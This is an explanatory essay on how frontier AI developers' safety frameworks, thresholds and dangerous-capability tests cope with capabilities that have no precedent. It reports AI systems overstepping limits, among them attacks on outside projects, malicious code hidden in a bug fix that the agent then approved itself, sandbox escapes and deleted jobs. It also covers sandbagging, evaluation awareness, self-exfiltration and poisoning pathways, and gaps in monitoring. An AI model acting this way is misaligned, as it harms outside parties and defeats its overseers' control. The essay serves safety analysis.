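# How AI developers' safety sign-off processes handle capabilities without precedent

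## What a safety sign-off is, and what makes a capability unprecedented

A safety sign-off is a decision by named people in a company that an AI model's risk is acceptable and that the model may move to its next stage of training, use or release. It matters most at the few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable models. These models write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Some of these abilities could also help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's network.

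Many of these developers have published a *frontier safety framework*, though the documents go by various names. Each is a policy on which severe risks the developer tests for and what it must do when a model reaches set levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. No AI system has done harm on that scale, so the companies are writing rules for events without precedent and applying them to models whose abilities are also new.

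### One model, from training to release

Juniper is an imaginary model that a developer is about to train. The steps below follow OpenAI's rules, which the company set out stage by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Before training a model, the developer lists the risks it will track. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It chose them by criteria such as whether the harm is plausible and measurable. For each area, staff write a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. From the threat model they derive *capability thresholds*, which are described levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

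Testers then run *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Juniper, for example, might be told to break into a practice network. A model can fail at something it is able to do because the testers prompted it badly, so they also work on *elicitation*, which means getting the most out of a model with better prompts, tools and further training. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to test versions of a model that it had tuned for misuse, with no protections switched on, and to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

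A model can make its own test results unreliable in two ways. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Both deserve attention because OpenAI lists sandbagging as a subject for research, and its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026, notes more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, according to extracts quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

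Suppose Juniper breaks into seven of ten practice networks. No score directly determines whether it has reached High, because the threshold describes the world outside the test, and people have to judge whether that description has come true. If they cannot tell, they may make a *precautionary designation*, which means treating the model as having crossed the threshold because the evidence cannot rule it out.

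When a model crosses a threshold, its developer applies *safeguards*: trained refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model. Under OpenAI's rules, a model at High needs suitable security during development and sufficient safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

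At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. They rely largely on written documents. The most demanding kind is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", suggesting that it thinks they are still far off.

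Juniper goes through this process more than once. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the model runs in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments with no live internet access. During internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use it for practical work, often before any public release. External deployment makes it available to customers. The model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. In early reviews, when nobody is sure how the model will behave, reviewers rely mostly on containment and monitoring. Later they rely more on the model's own good behavior and on controls built into the product.

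If Juniper passes sign-off, the developer publishes a *system card*, which reports the model's tests and the developer's safety decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training, internal deployment, each tracked area of capability, threat models and safeguards. Anthropic also issues a periodic *risk report*, which assesses the catastrophic risk from all its models together. After sign-off, the developer continues to monitor the model. OpenAI does this for its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, so that evidence from real use can reach the people who judge the next model.

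Reviewers sometimes refuse or delay a release. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But a high danger rating does not necessarily block release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after rating it Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two areas. Reaching a threshold changes what reviewers must find sufficient to approve the release.

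Checklist items are only one part of this process, though people often call the whole of it a checklist. An item is a single requirement that someone can tick off, such as running the network exercises on the latest version of Juniper. A *gate* is a point in development that Juniper may not pass without a safety review. The framework is the policy that sets the items, places the gates and names the people who decide. The difference between items and gates matters for unfamiliar abilities because an item covers only what its writer thought of, so staff can tick every item for a model that is dangerous in a way none of them covers. Reviewers at a gate can in principle stop a model for a reason the framework doesn't mention, provided somebody has noticed it.

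### If a model can do X, then Y

Most frameworks are based on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. For example, if Juniper can give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon, the developer must have strong protections against misuse before releasing Juniper.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* explains that a concrete trigger keeps a developer from building expensive safeguards too early or too late. The Forum splits the commitment to add safeguards into two thresholds, applied in sequence. An "enabling capability" threshold marks the point where a model could contribute to extreme harm without safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment" threshold is the standard for deciding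 whether the model may go ahead with safeguards in place.

All of this depends on someone having described X beforehand, because testers build their tests from that description. Without it they have no test for X, and the "then" never takes effect. Outsiders can't tell whether the condition has not yet been met or nobody is able to detect it. Safeguards also take time to build, so a description written only when the capability appears comes late.

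Describing X in advance is harder for AI developers than for older industries. A nuclear engineer can often put a number on a risk from the past failure rates of components. Frontier Model Forum members have little history to draw on, so their estimates are mostly qualitative, and where numbers exist they often come from consulting experts. A developer will miss things if it describes only what it has evidence for, but describing everything it can imagine would give its testers too many speculative risks to work through. OpenAI described its first list of risks as a minimal set of "tripwires" for the catastrophes it could reasonably envision, conceded that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", and called its estimates of risk levels speculative.

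### Three kinds of capability without precedent

The if-then promise can run into trouble in different places, depending on what is new about the capability.

The mildest case is *a listed capability at a level never seen before*. OpenAI has had a Critical level for cybersecurity since 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. The capability was already listed, and someone was testing for it.

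OpenAI's 2025 framework does not specify Y, the safeguard standard, for the Critical level. It only instructs the company to halt further development until it has specified one. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that some Astra training and testing already met new security requirements, that a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had upgraded their environments, and that the company planned to update its framework. In effect, OpenAI was working out Y while part of the work on the model was paused.

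*A new behaviour assembled from known abilities* is harder to catch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models, in July 2026 while trying to complete a task. OpenAI already tracked cyberattack as a risk, and it had put long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, on a second list of abilities for further research. It had also warned in its 2025 framework that the two together could let a model get past sandboxing and monitoring. But the cyber thresholds describe what a model *can* do, so none of them covers a model that attacks an outside company, unasked, in the course of its work.

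Tests of individual capabilities can be accurate and still miss what those capabilities do in combination. OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* that it often creates its fixed tests after identifying a failure. The set it used for GPT-6.2 includes a test for agents that carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. Tests created after a failure are good at detecting that failure if it recurs.

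The remaining kind is *a capability outside every listed category*. Clear real cases are hard to find, so this example is invented. Suppose Juniper turned out to be able to identify the author of almost any anonymous text from a few paragraphs. A government could use it to unmask thousands of informants and dissidents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tabulates the threat models of twelve developers. None of them covers this ability, unless it falls under a catch-all such as "misuse" in the framework of the Korean company Naver. Juniper's testers would have no test to run for it, and its reviewers would have no threshold to consult. The ability would be considered only if somebody spotted it, by accident or through open-ended exploration, and had the standing to raise it. OpenAI provided for this possibility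 in 2023 with a continuing process to search for "unknown unknowns" and add new categories.

Which of these kinds a capability belongs to can depend on the company's list. Persuasion was one of OpenAI's four tracked categories in 2023. In 2025 the company moved it out of the framework, to be handled through its rules on model behaviour and product use. Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation. The same large increase in a model's ability to persuade people could therefore be a new level of a listed capability at Google DeepMind and fall outside the framework at OpenAI.

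### Where the frameworks came from

Developers were holding back models on safety grounds before they had published rules for doing so. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The stages were something like gates, but OpenAI had not published thresholds in advance for what would stop the next version or let it through.

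METR introduced the idea of a standing policy in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year, and OpenAI followed on 18 December with a "beta" of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's framework used simple if-then rules. Staff would score each category of risk from low to critical, before and after safeguards. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards on, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework. Four more companies signed later.

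In March 2025 METR counted twelve developers that had published a frontier AI safety policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. It found the same twelve in December 2025. According to METR's list of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories had published no such policy (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI), IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Frontier Model Forum puts the number at "more than a dozen" firms, perhaps because it counts documents like IBM's and Samsung's.

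The count of twelve is for December 2025 and may well be too low now. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The documents counted have also changed. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 when METR counted it and had reached version 3.4 in METR's *Published company policies* by November 2026. OpenAI (2026) added a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

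Not all twelve frameworks contain the full if-then promise. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to full elicitation in seven. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, still judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

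## How the list of risks is drawn up, and what it leaves out

At OpenAI a risk begins as a candidate. Staff assess it using their own research and advice from academics, subject specialists, industry bodies and the US government. OpenAI then compares the candidate with five criteria from its 2025 framework, and tracks the capability behind it if the risk meets all of them:

- Plausible: staff can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
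- Measurable: testers can build or borrow evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could be large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could already cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

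A capability that meets every criterion becomes a Tracked Category. The Safety Advisory Group approves its threat model, and testers measure the capability in every deployment the framework covers. One that fails a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm may become a Research Category. OpenAI then works on the threat model and on ways to measure the capability, and the advisory group periodically considers whether the results justify changing the rules.

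The 2025 framework has five Research Categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons, and autonomous replication (a model's ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources). None has a threshold that can stop a model, but they can add to what reviewers ask for once a model reaches a threshold in a Tracked Category. For instance, if a model rates High in any Tracked Category, OpenAI suggests responding to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on the safeguards against the model causing harm on its own initiative.

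OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's framework. Such borrowing may help explain why developers' lists are so similar. It also makes their agreement weaker evidence that the lists are complete.

### Three companies, three lists

Anthropic organises its list by threat model. The company wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the August report covers four: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and new kinds of these weapons. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's own reasoning leads it towards conduct that a fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable.

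Google DeepMind's staff look for ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum capability it would need to contribute to that harm. They call this a critical capability level. The third version of the company's framework, from September 2025, sets these levels for several kinds of misuse and for AI research, and takes a more tentative approach to models that might undermine human control.

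| Risk | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, August 2026 risk report | Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two threat models | Critical capability level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Not among the four | Critical capability level |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | No threat model of its own | Critical capability level |
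| AI that speeds up research | Tracked, for AI research | Threat model | Critical capability levels, for AI research |
| A model acting against its developer | Spread over several Research Categories | Threat model | Tentative levels |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | No threat model of its own | Critical capability level |

Anthropic's column is blank for cyberattack, which is surprising because the company's models are very good at it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks the reasoning is that a cyberattack is not catastrophic enough by itself. He accepts that as an argument but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with the risk in practice anyway.

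According to ai.rud.is, tests before release showed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was a big step up in offensive cyber ability. Anthropic kept it from general release until stronger safeguards were ready, then released a version called Fable 5 with the same weights and broader blocking. It held the model back even though its scaling policy has no threshold for this risk, which is encouraging about the company's judgement. But outsiders have no published standard for checking whether it held Mythos 5 back for long enough.

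A risk category can be on the list and still omit some of the ways that harm could occur. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons now depends on whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

### When nobody can measure a capability

Under OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, the capabilities people understand least are the least likely to hold up a release. If Juniper might be able to do something terrible that nobody knows how to test for, that risk fails the criterion, so OpenAI can study it but has no threshold at which to stop the model.

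Something like this happened with nuclear weapons, which OpenAI tracked in 2023 in one category with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. In 2025 it made nuclear and radiological capabilities a Research Category. It pointed to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which are a good reason to worry less. It also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, but that limit tells us very little about how much a model could help. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with these weapons and tests the refusals.

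An obvious objection is that reviewers cannot apply a threshold without a way to measure the capability. If nobody can tell whether Juniper has the capability, reviewers must stop every model, let every model through, or make decisions that depend on who is reviewing. A threshold that nobody can apply would also make the framework look stricter than it is.

This reply is convincing about thresholds but less so about gates, because reviewers can keep a model in a sandbox for longer, or give it to fewer people, without knowing exactly what it can do. OpenAI already accepts a version of this for sandbagging. If testers can't overcome it, they may assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. OpenAI could treat other unmeasured capabilities similarly, though this would sometimes delay harmless models.

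A capability can also stop being measurable. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), quoted Anthropic's August report on an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", but it kept automated research on its list. A strict reading of OpenAI's criterion could require it to drop a category once the capability outgrew the tests, although OpenAI would presumably try to build harder tests first.

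### Persuasion

OpenAI's list of risks once included persuasion, with thresholds for how persuasive a model was. In 2023 OpenAI rated a model Medium if its content was about as persuasive as a typical opinion article or a conversation with a random person. A High model could match a "country-wide change agent", somebody able to shift a whole nation's politics. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

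OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. In the new version, it explained that many of the risks need society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but it didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

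Since then, researchers have measured persuasion in some detail. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers published the first version in June and later added a follow-up from September. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

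The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the top performer in each group except the random laypeople won £1,000. The best laypeople came from a tournament of 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
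| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, based on separate estimates for each experiment. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

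The likely explanation is the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under the limits. Their accuracy seemed to matter little. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were bad at telling them apart.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

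These results put the tested models above Medium on OpenAI's old scale, since they moved opinions almost three times as far as random laypeople did. The models fall well short of Critical, which would mean persuading almost anyone to act against their own interest. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, and changing one's mind about a policy is much less than acting against one's interest. It is hard to say whether the models reached High, because a short chat with a paid volunteer reveals little about the ability to sway a whole country. OpenAI's 2023 rules would have required it to answer that question before a release, but its framework has not required this since April 2025.

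Persuasion evidently meets the "measurable" criterion. If it fails, it probably fails on severity or on the last criterion, and the follow-up partly supports OpenAI here. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An effect that fades like this looks repairable. But elections happen on a particular day, and a government elected because of a temporary swing stays in office after the swing has faded.

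OpenAI's decision is therefore defensible under its own criteria, and the disagreement is about those criteria. They suit a harm that arrives as one disaster but fit badly with one made up of millions of small effects, none of them severe or permanent. We can't estimate the total effect from the experiments, because participants were paid to sit through a long text conversation, which most voters would not do. The experiments also used older models than the ones developers now sign off, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may be more persuasive.

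In 2023, the old category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), both of which now appear in the definitions of OpenAI's Research Categories. But persuasion could also affect sign-off itself, if a model won over its own overseers. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's automated monitoring skips any step in which a model uses no tools, so it would presumably miss a model that was only trying to persuade the person it was talking to.

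### Looking for risks that nobody has listed

Juniper's hypothetical ability to unmask anonymous writers would meet OpenAI's five criteria fairly well. Testers could measure it with texts whose authors they already knew, and a government that used it to hunt down thousands of informants could do severe, irreversible harm. It is missing from the list because nobody proposed it, so a developer also needs a way to come up with candidate risks.

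OpenAI's 2023 framework made its Preparedness team responsible for watching for "unknown unknowns", partly by following new research and observed misuse. The team was to report every month to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. Any team that wanted to add a risk category had to submit draft wording and the evidence for and against the addition. The leadership decided whether to add it, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board could overrule the decision. The Preparedness team could ask for a fast track if a severe risk was developing quickly.

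This process gave employees a way to raise concerns, but it called for evidence about risks that, by definition, nobody had studied. In the 2025 version, the general risk assessment replaces this process, and OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant. Most of the categories in that version are reorganized from the 2023 list. The closest to a new one is sandbagging, which is a way for a model to undermine tests rather than a new way to harm the public. OpenAI has not said whether its search for unknown unknowns led it to add sandbagging.

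Open-ended red-teaming is a more direct approach. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and in open-ended red-teaming they are not told which weaknesses to look for. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes red-teaming by experts, but only to check whether a model has crossed a threshold already on the list. These experts might find something else, but looking for it is not part of their assignment.

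Staff can also search records of how models behave in use. Anthropic's monitors look for signs such as deception, sabotage and attempts to avoid observation. Mowshowitz would have them also flag any behaviour they can't explain. This seems like an easy improvement, since a new kind of behaviour will often just look odd at first. But it would produce many false alarms, and Anthropic's researchers manually review only about 50 cases a week.

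Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks their model could pose to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decide whether any of them is a systemic risk. The Code calls for open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. OpenAI signed it, so the company must assess manipulation to comply with the Code, even though its own framework leaves out persuasion.

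### Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient

Threat modelling is the most common way of finding risks. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims that its threat modelling for misalignment is sufficient. This claim covers only the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, so even if it is true, it doesn't justify leaving cyberattack or manipulation without their own threat models.

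Anthropic lists eight pathways. A model could:

- hold back effort on safety research
- sabotage particular safety research
- leave backdoors in code for later models to use
- poison the training data of later models
- copy itself out of the company and operate independently
- keep running inside the company without permission
- undermine research at other AI developers
- undermine decisions in major governments

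Anthropic then divides the risk from misaligned models into three parts:

total risk = risk along the eight pathways + risk along other pathways + risk from deliberate engineering

The last part covers people or AI systems that make a model misaligned on purpose. Most of the analysis concerns the eight pathways, where Anthropic breaks each kind of risk into the chance that the misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that isn't prevented. The claim of sufficiency has to account for all of the expected harm. Anthropic essentially argues that its staff thought carefully about what could go wrong and found these pathways, and that for each one, either a catastrophe is unlikely or the company would catch the problem in time.

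A test in July 2026 somewhat weakens this argument. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models that had live internet access. According to ai.rud.is, models acted against real targets in ten of the runs, and Mythos 5, with its normal safeguards removed, took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden in it, then used a second account to approve its own change.

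None of the eight pathways clearly describes an attack on an unrelated software project. Anthropic could fairly answer that the list covers catastrophes and that this attack was not one. Still, it raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of these events, while maintaining that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". The raters therefore took account of something the formal arguments left out. That was sensible, but it suggests that the threat modelling was insufficient.

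The definition of misalignment also excludes honest mistakes, such as careless code. Yet Anthropic reported that unmonitored agents, running with permission checks switched off, had deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. The company believes that the agent responsible meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the company is right, the model was not misaligned in Anthropic's sense, and a much worse accident of the same kind would also fall outside the threat model.

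Mowshowitz considers the eight pathways useful and even necessary, but disputes that ruling them out rules out everything else. He compares this to testing in machine learning, where developers judge a model on questions they kept out of its training, because good answers to questions it has already seen prove little. Anthropic wrote the eight pathways and worked out its answers to them, so its success against them is weak evidence about pathways it has not thought of.

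There has been one small test of the kind he has in mind, though on a different list. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in February and March 2026 and found several weaknesses the company had not known about, none as severe as those it already knew. This is modest evidence that Anthropic can think of the worst problems itself, at least in a system it built. It could test its list of eight pathways in a similar way, by asking outsiders who have not seen the list to write their own and then comparing the two.

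## How tests look for abilities not seen before

### What starts a full assessment

A full round of dangerous-capability tests can take about a month, so developers need a rule for when to run one. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the strict rule in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023: the company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and also every three months.

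*Effective compute* is a single measure that combines the size of a training run with improvements in training methods. Suppose Juniper is trained with twice the computing power of its predecessor, but better methods make it perform as well as the predecessor would have with four times the power. Juniper's effective compute is then four times its predecessor's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger but allowed six months between assessments. Staff would first run a quick check. They would then do a full assessment if effective compute had risen fourfold on relevant tasks since the last one, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The policy tracked those improvements by time because Anthropic had no good way to measure how much they helped. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time.

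Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that a round of tests in 2024 finished three days late, and that it lengthened the interval between tests to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The objection in the LessWrong post is that Anthropic had promised to run the quick check only "routinely", which is not a deadline. Both points seem fair, because hurried testers find less, but a longer interval gives an unnoticed ability more time to do harm.

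Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no compute multiple. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only its own staff use, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

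The policy doesn't set a numerical threshold for "significantly", and the 30 days begin only after someone has made the determination. If Juniper is in internal use and has a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed, the 30 days never begin. The regular risk reports don't fully solve this, because they must cover every public model but only the internal models that Anthropic has already judged significantly riskier.

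OpenAI's trigger was once a doubling of effective compute. Since 2025, it has instead applied its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. This covers every frontier model it plans to release, and agents used only inside the company if they are a big enough advance. It also sensibly covers major changes to an old model's circumstances, such as letting customers fine-tune it, because a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. Smaller updates count if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which again requires someone to have noticed the increase.

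A numerical trigger is easy to audit, but it responds only to abilities that affect the measured tasks. A trigger based on judgement can respond to any ability, but only if somebody sees a reason for concern. A fixed date depends on neither measured effects nor concern, so it is the best trigger for an ability that nobody suspects. Anthropic could close much of the gap in its current policy by putting all its internal models on the same schedule as its public ones.

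### From cheap tests to expensive ones

OpenAI begins with automated tests, for which staff decide in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive" with experts, outside testers or laboratory studies. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra in August 2026 after expert assessments and only a few days of internal tests.

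According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some automated tests can help rule out a capability, but a model that passes them has not necessarily reached the threshold. Running these tests first saves a lot of expert time, but experts may never examine a model that scores low.

**Automated benchmarks** are sets of problems that a computer can mark. Anthropic ran one on Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The benchmark contained 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

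Benchmarks are good at showing that a listed capability has reached a new level, until models can solve nearly all the problems. In September, Anthropic could use the hacking benchmark ExploitBench to show that Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Opus 5. Two months later, Mowshowitz called the same benchmark "essentially saturated" in his review of the Mythos 5.2 system card. Benchmarks are much worse at revealing new behaviours or unlisted abilities, because they score only what their authors thought to test.

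Developers can sometimes use an easy test in place of a hard one. In 2025, Anthropic considered it enough to check whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that couldn't do these tasks surely couldn't replace a researcher. This kind of early checkpoint is easy to run and convincing while models fail it, but it stops being useful once they pass.

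**Tasks with tools** give a model a goal and a computer and let it choose its own steps. OpenAI's biology tests, for example, check whether a model can answer questions and whether it can order precursor materials online. Letting the model choose its steps can reveal a new behaviour that combines known abilities.

Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A test of hacking skill would not have shown this decline, because the later models were at least as good at hacking. The trend is encouraging, but Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes the decline harder to interpret.

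**Expert-led attempts** are more open-ended. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave specialists 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In extracts that Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

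This exercise gives much more information than a benchmark score. It showed that the model was a big help with literature and computation but had poor scientific judgement. An expert might also notice an odd combination of skills that no one had planned to test. Mowshowitz still doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance, and he wants to know what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. The second objection seems right to me for testing in general, because if nobody writes down beforehand what result would be worrying, each modest improvement can look acceptable compared with the last one.

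Experts are also the testers most likely to find an ability outside every listed category, if they have time to explore. Before the release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's testers had it design three working electronic devices and formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These feats are harmless, but somebody would probably discover a dangerous unlisted ability in much the same way, by giving the model a difficult job and seeing it succeed.

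**Human uplift trials** compare people who attempt a task with a model's help and similar people who attempt it without. They suit OpenAI's High threshold for biology well because that threshold is also comparative. To reach it, a model must give novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. The estimates from Anthropic's expert exercise are weaker evidence of uplift because they are based on the opinions of participants and graders.

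Uplift trials are slow, and small ones are hard to interpret. For example, 8 of 20 novices might succeed with Juniper and 3 of 20 without it. Even if Juniper made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about one trial in six. A trial can show that a listed capability has reached a new level, and participants may happen to find an unexpected way of using the model. But it is unlikely to reveal an unlisted ability, because the organisers have to choose the task first.

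### Getting the most out of a model

All of these results depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose Juniper refuses 95 of 100 questions about a dangerous pathogen and answers the other five correctly. Its score of 5% mostly measures how often it refuses. An attacker might get past the refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safety training) or steal the model and train it to stop refusing.

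Safety training can hide a model's abilities, so Anthropic's 2025 policy had staff test models without it and assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible. OpenAI tests a version of its model that almost never refuses requests, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and manage long tasks). If the company plans to publish a model's weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, because attackers could do the same.

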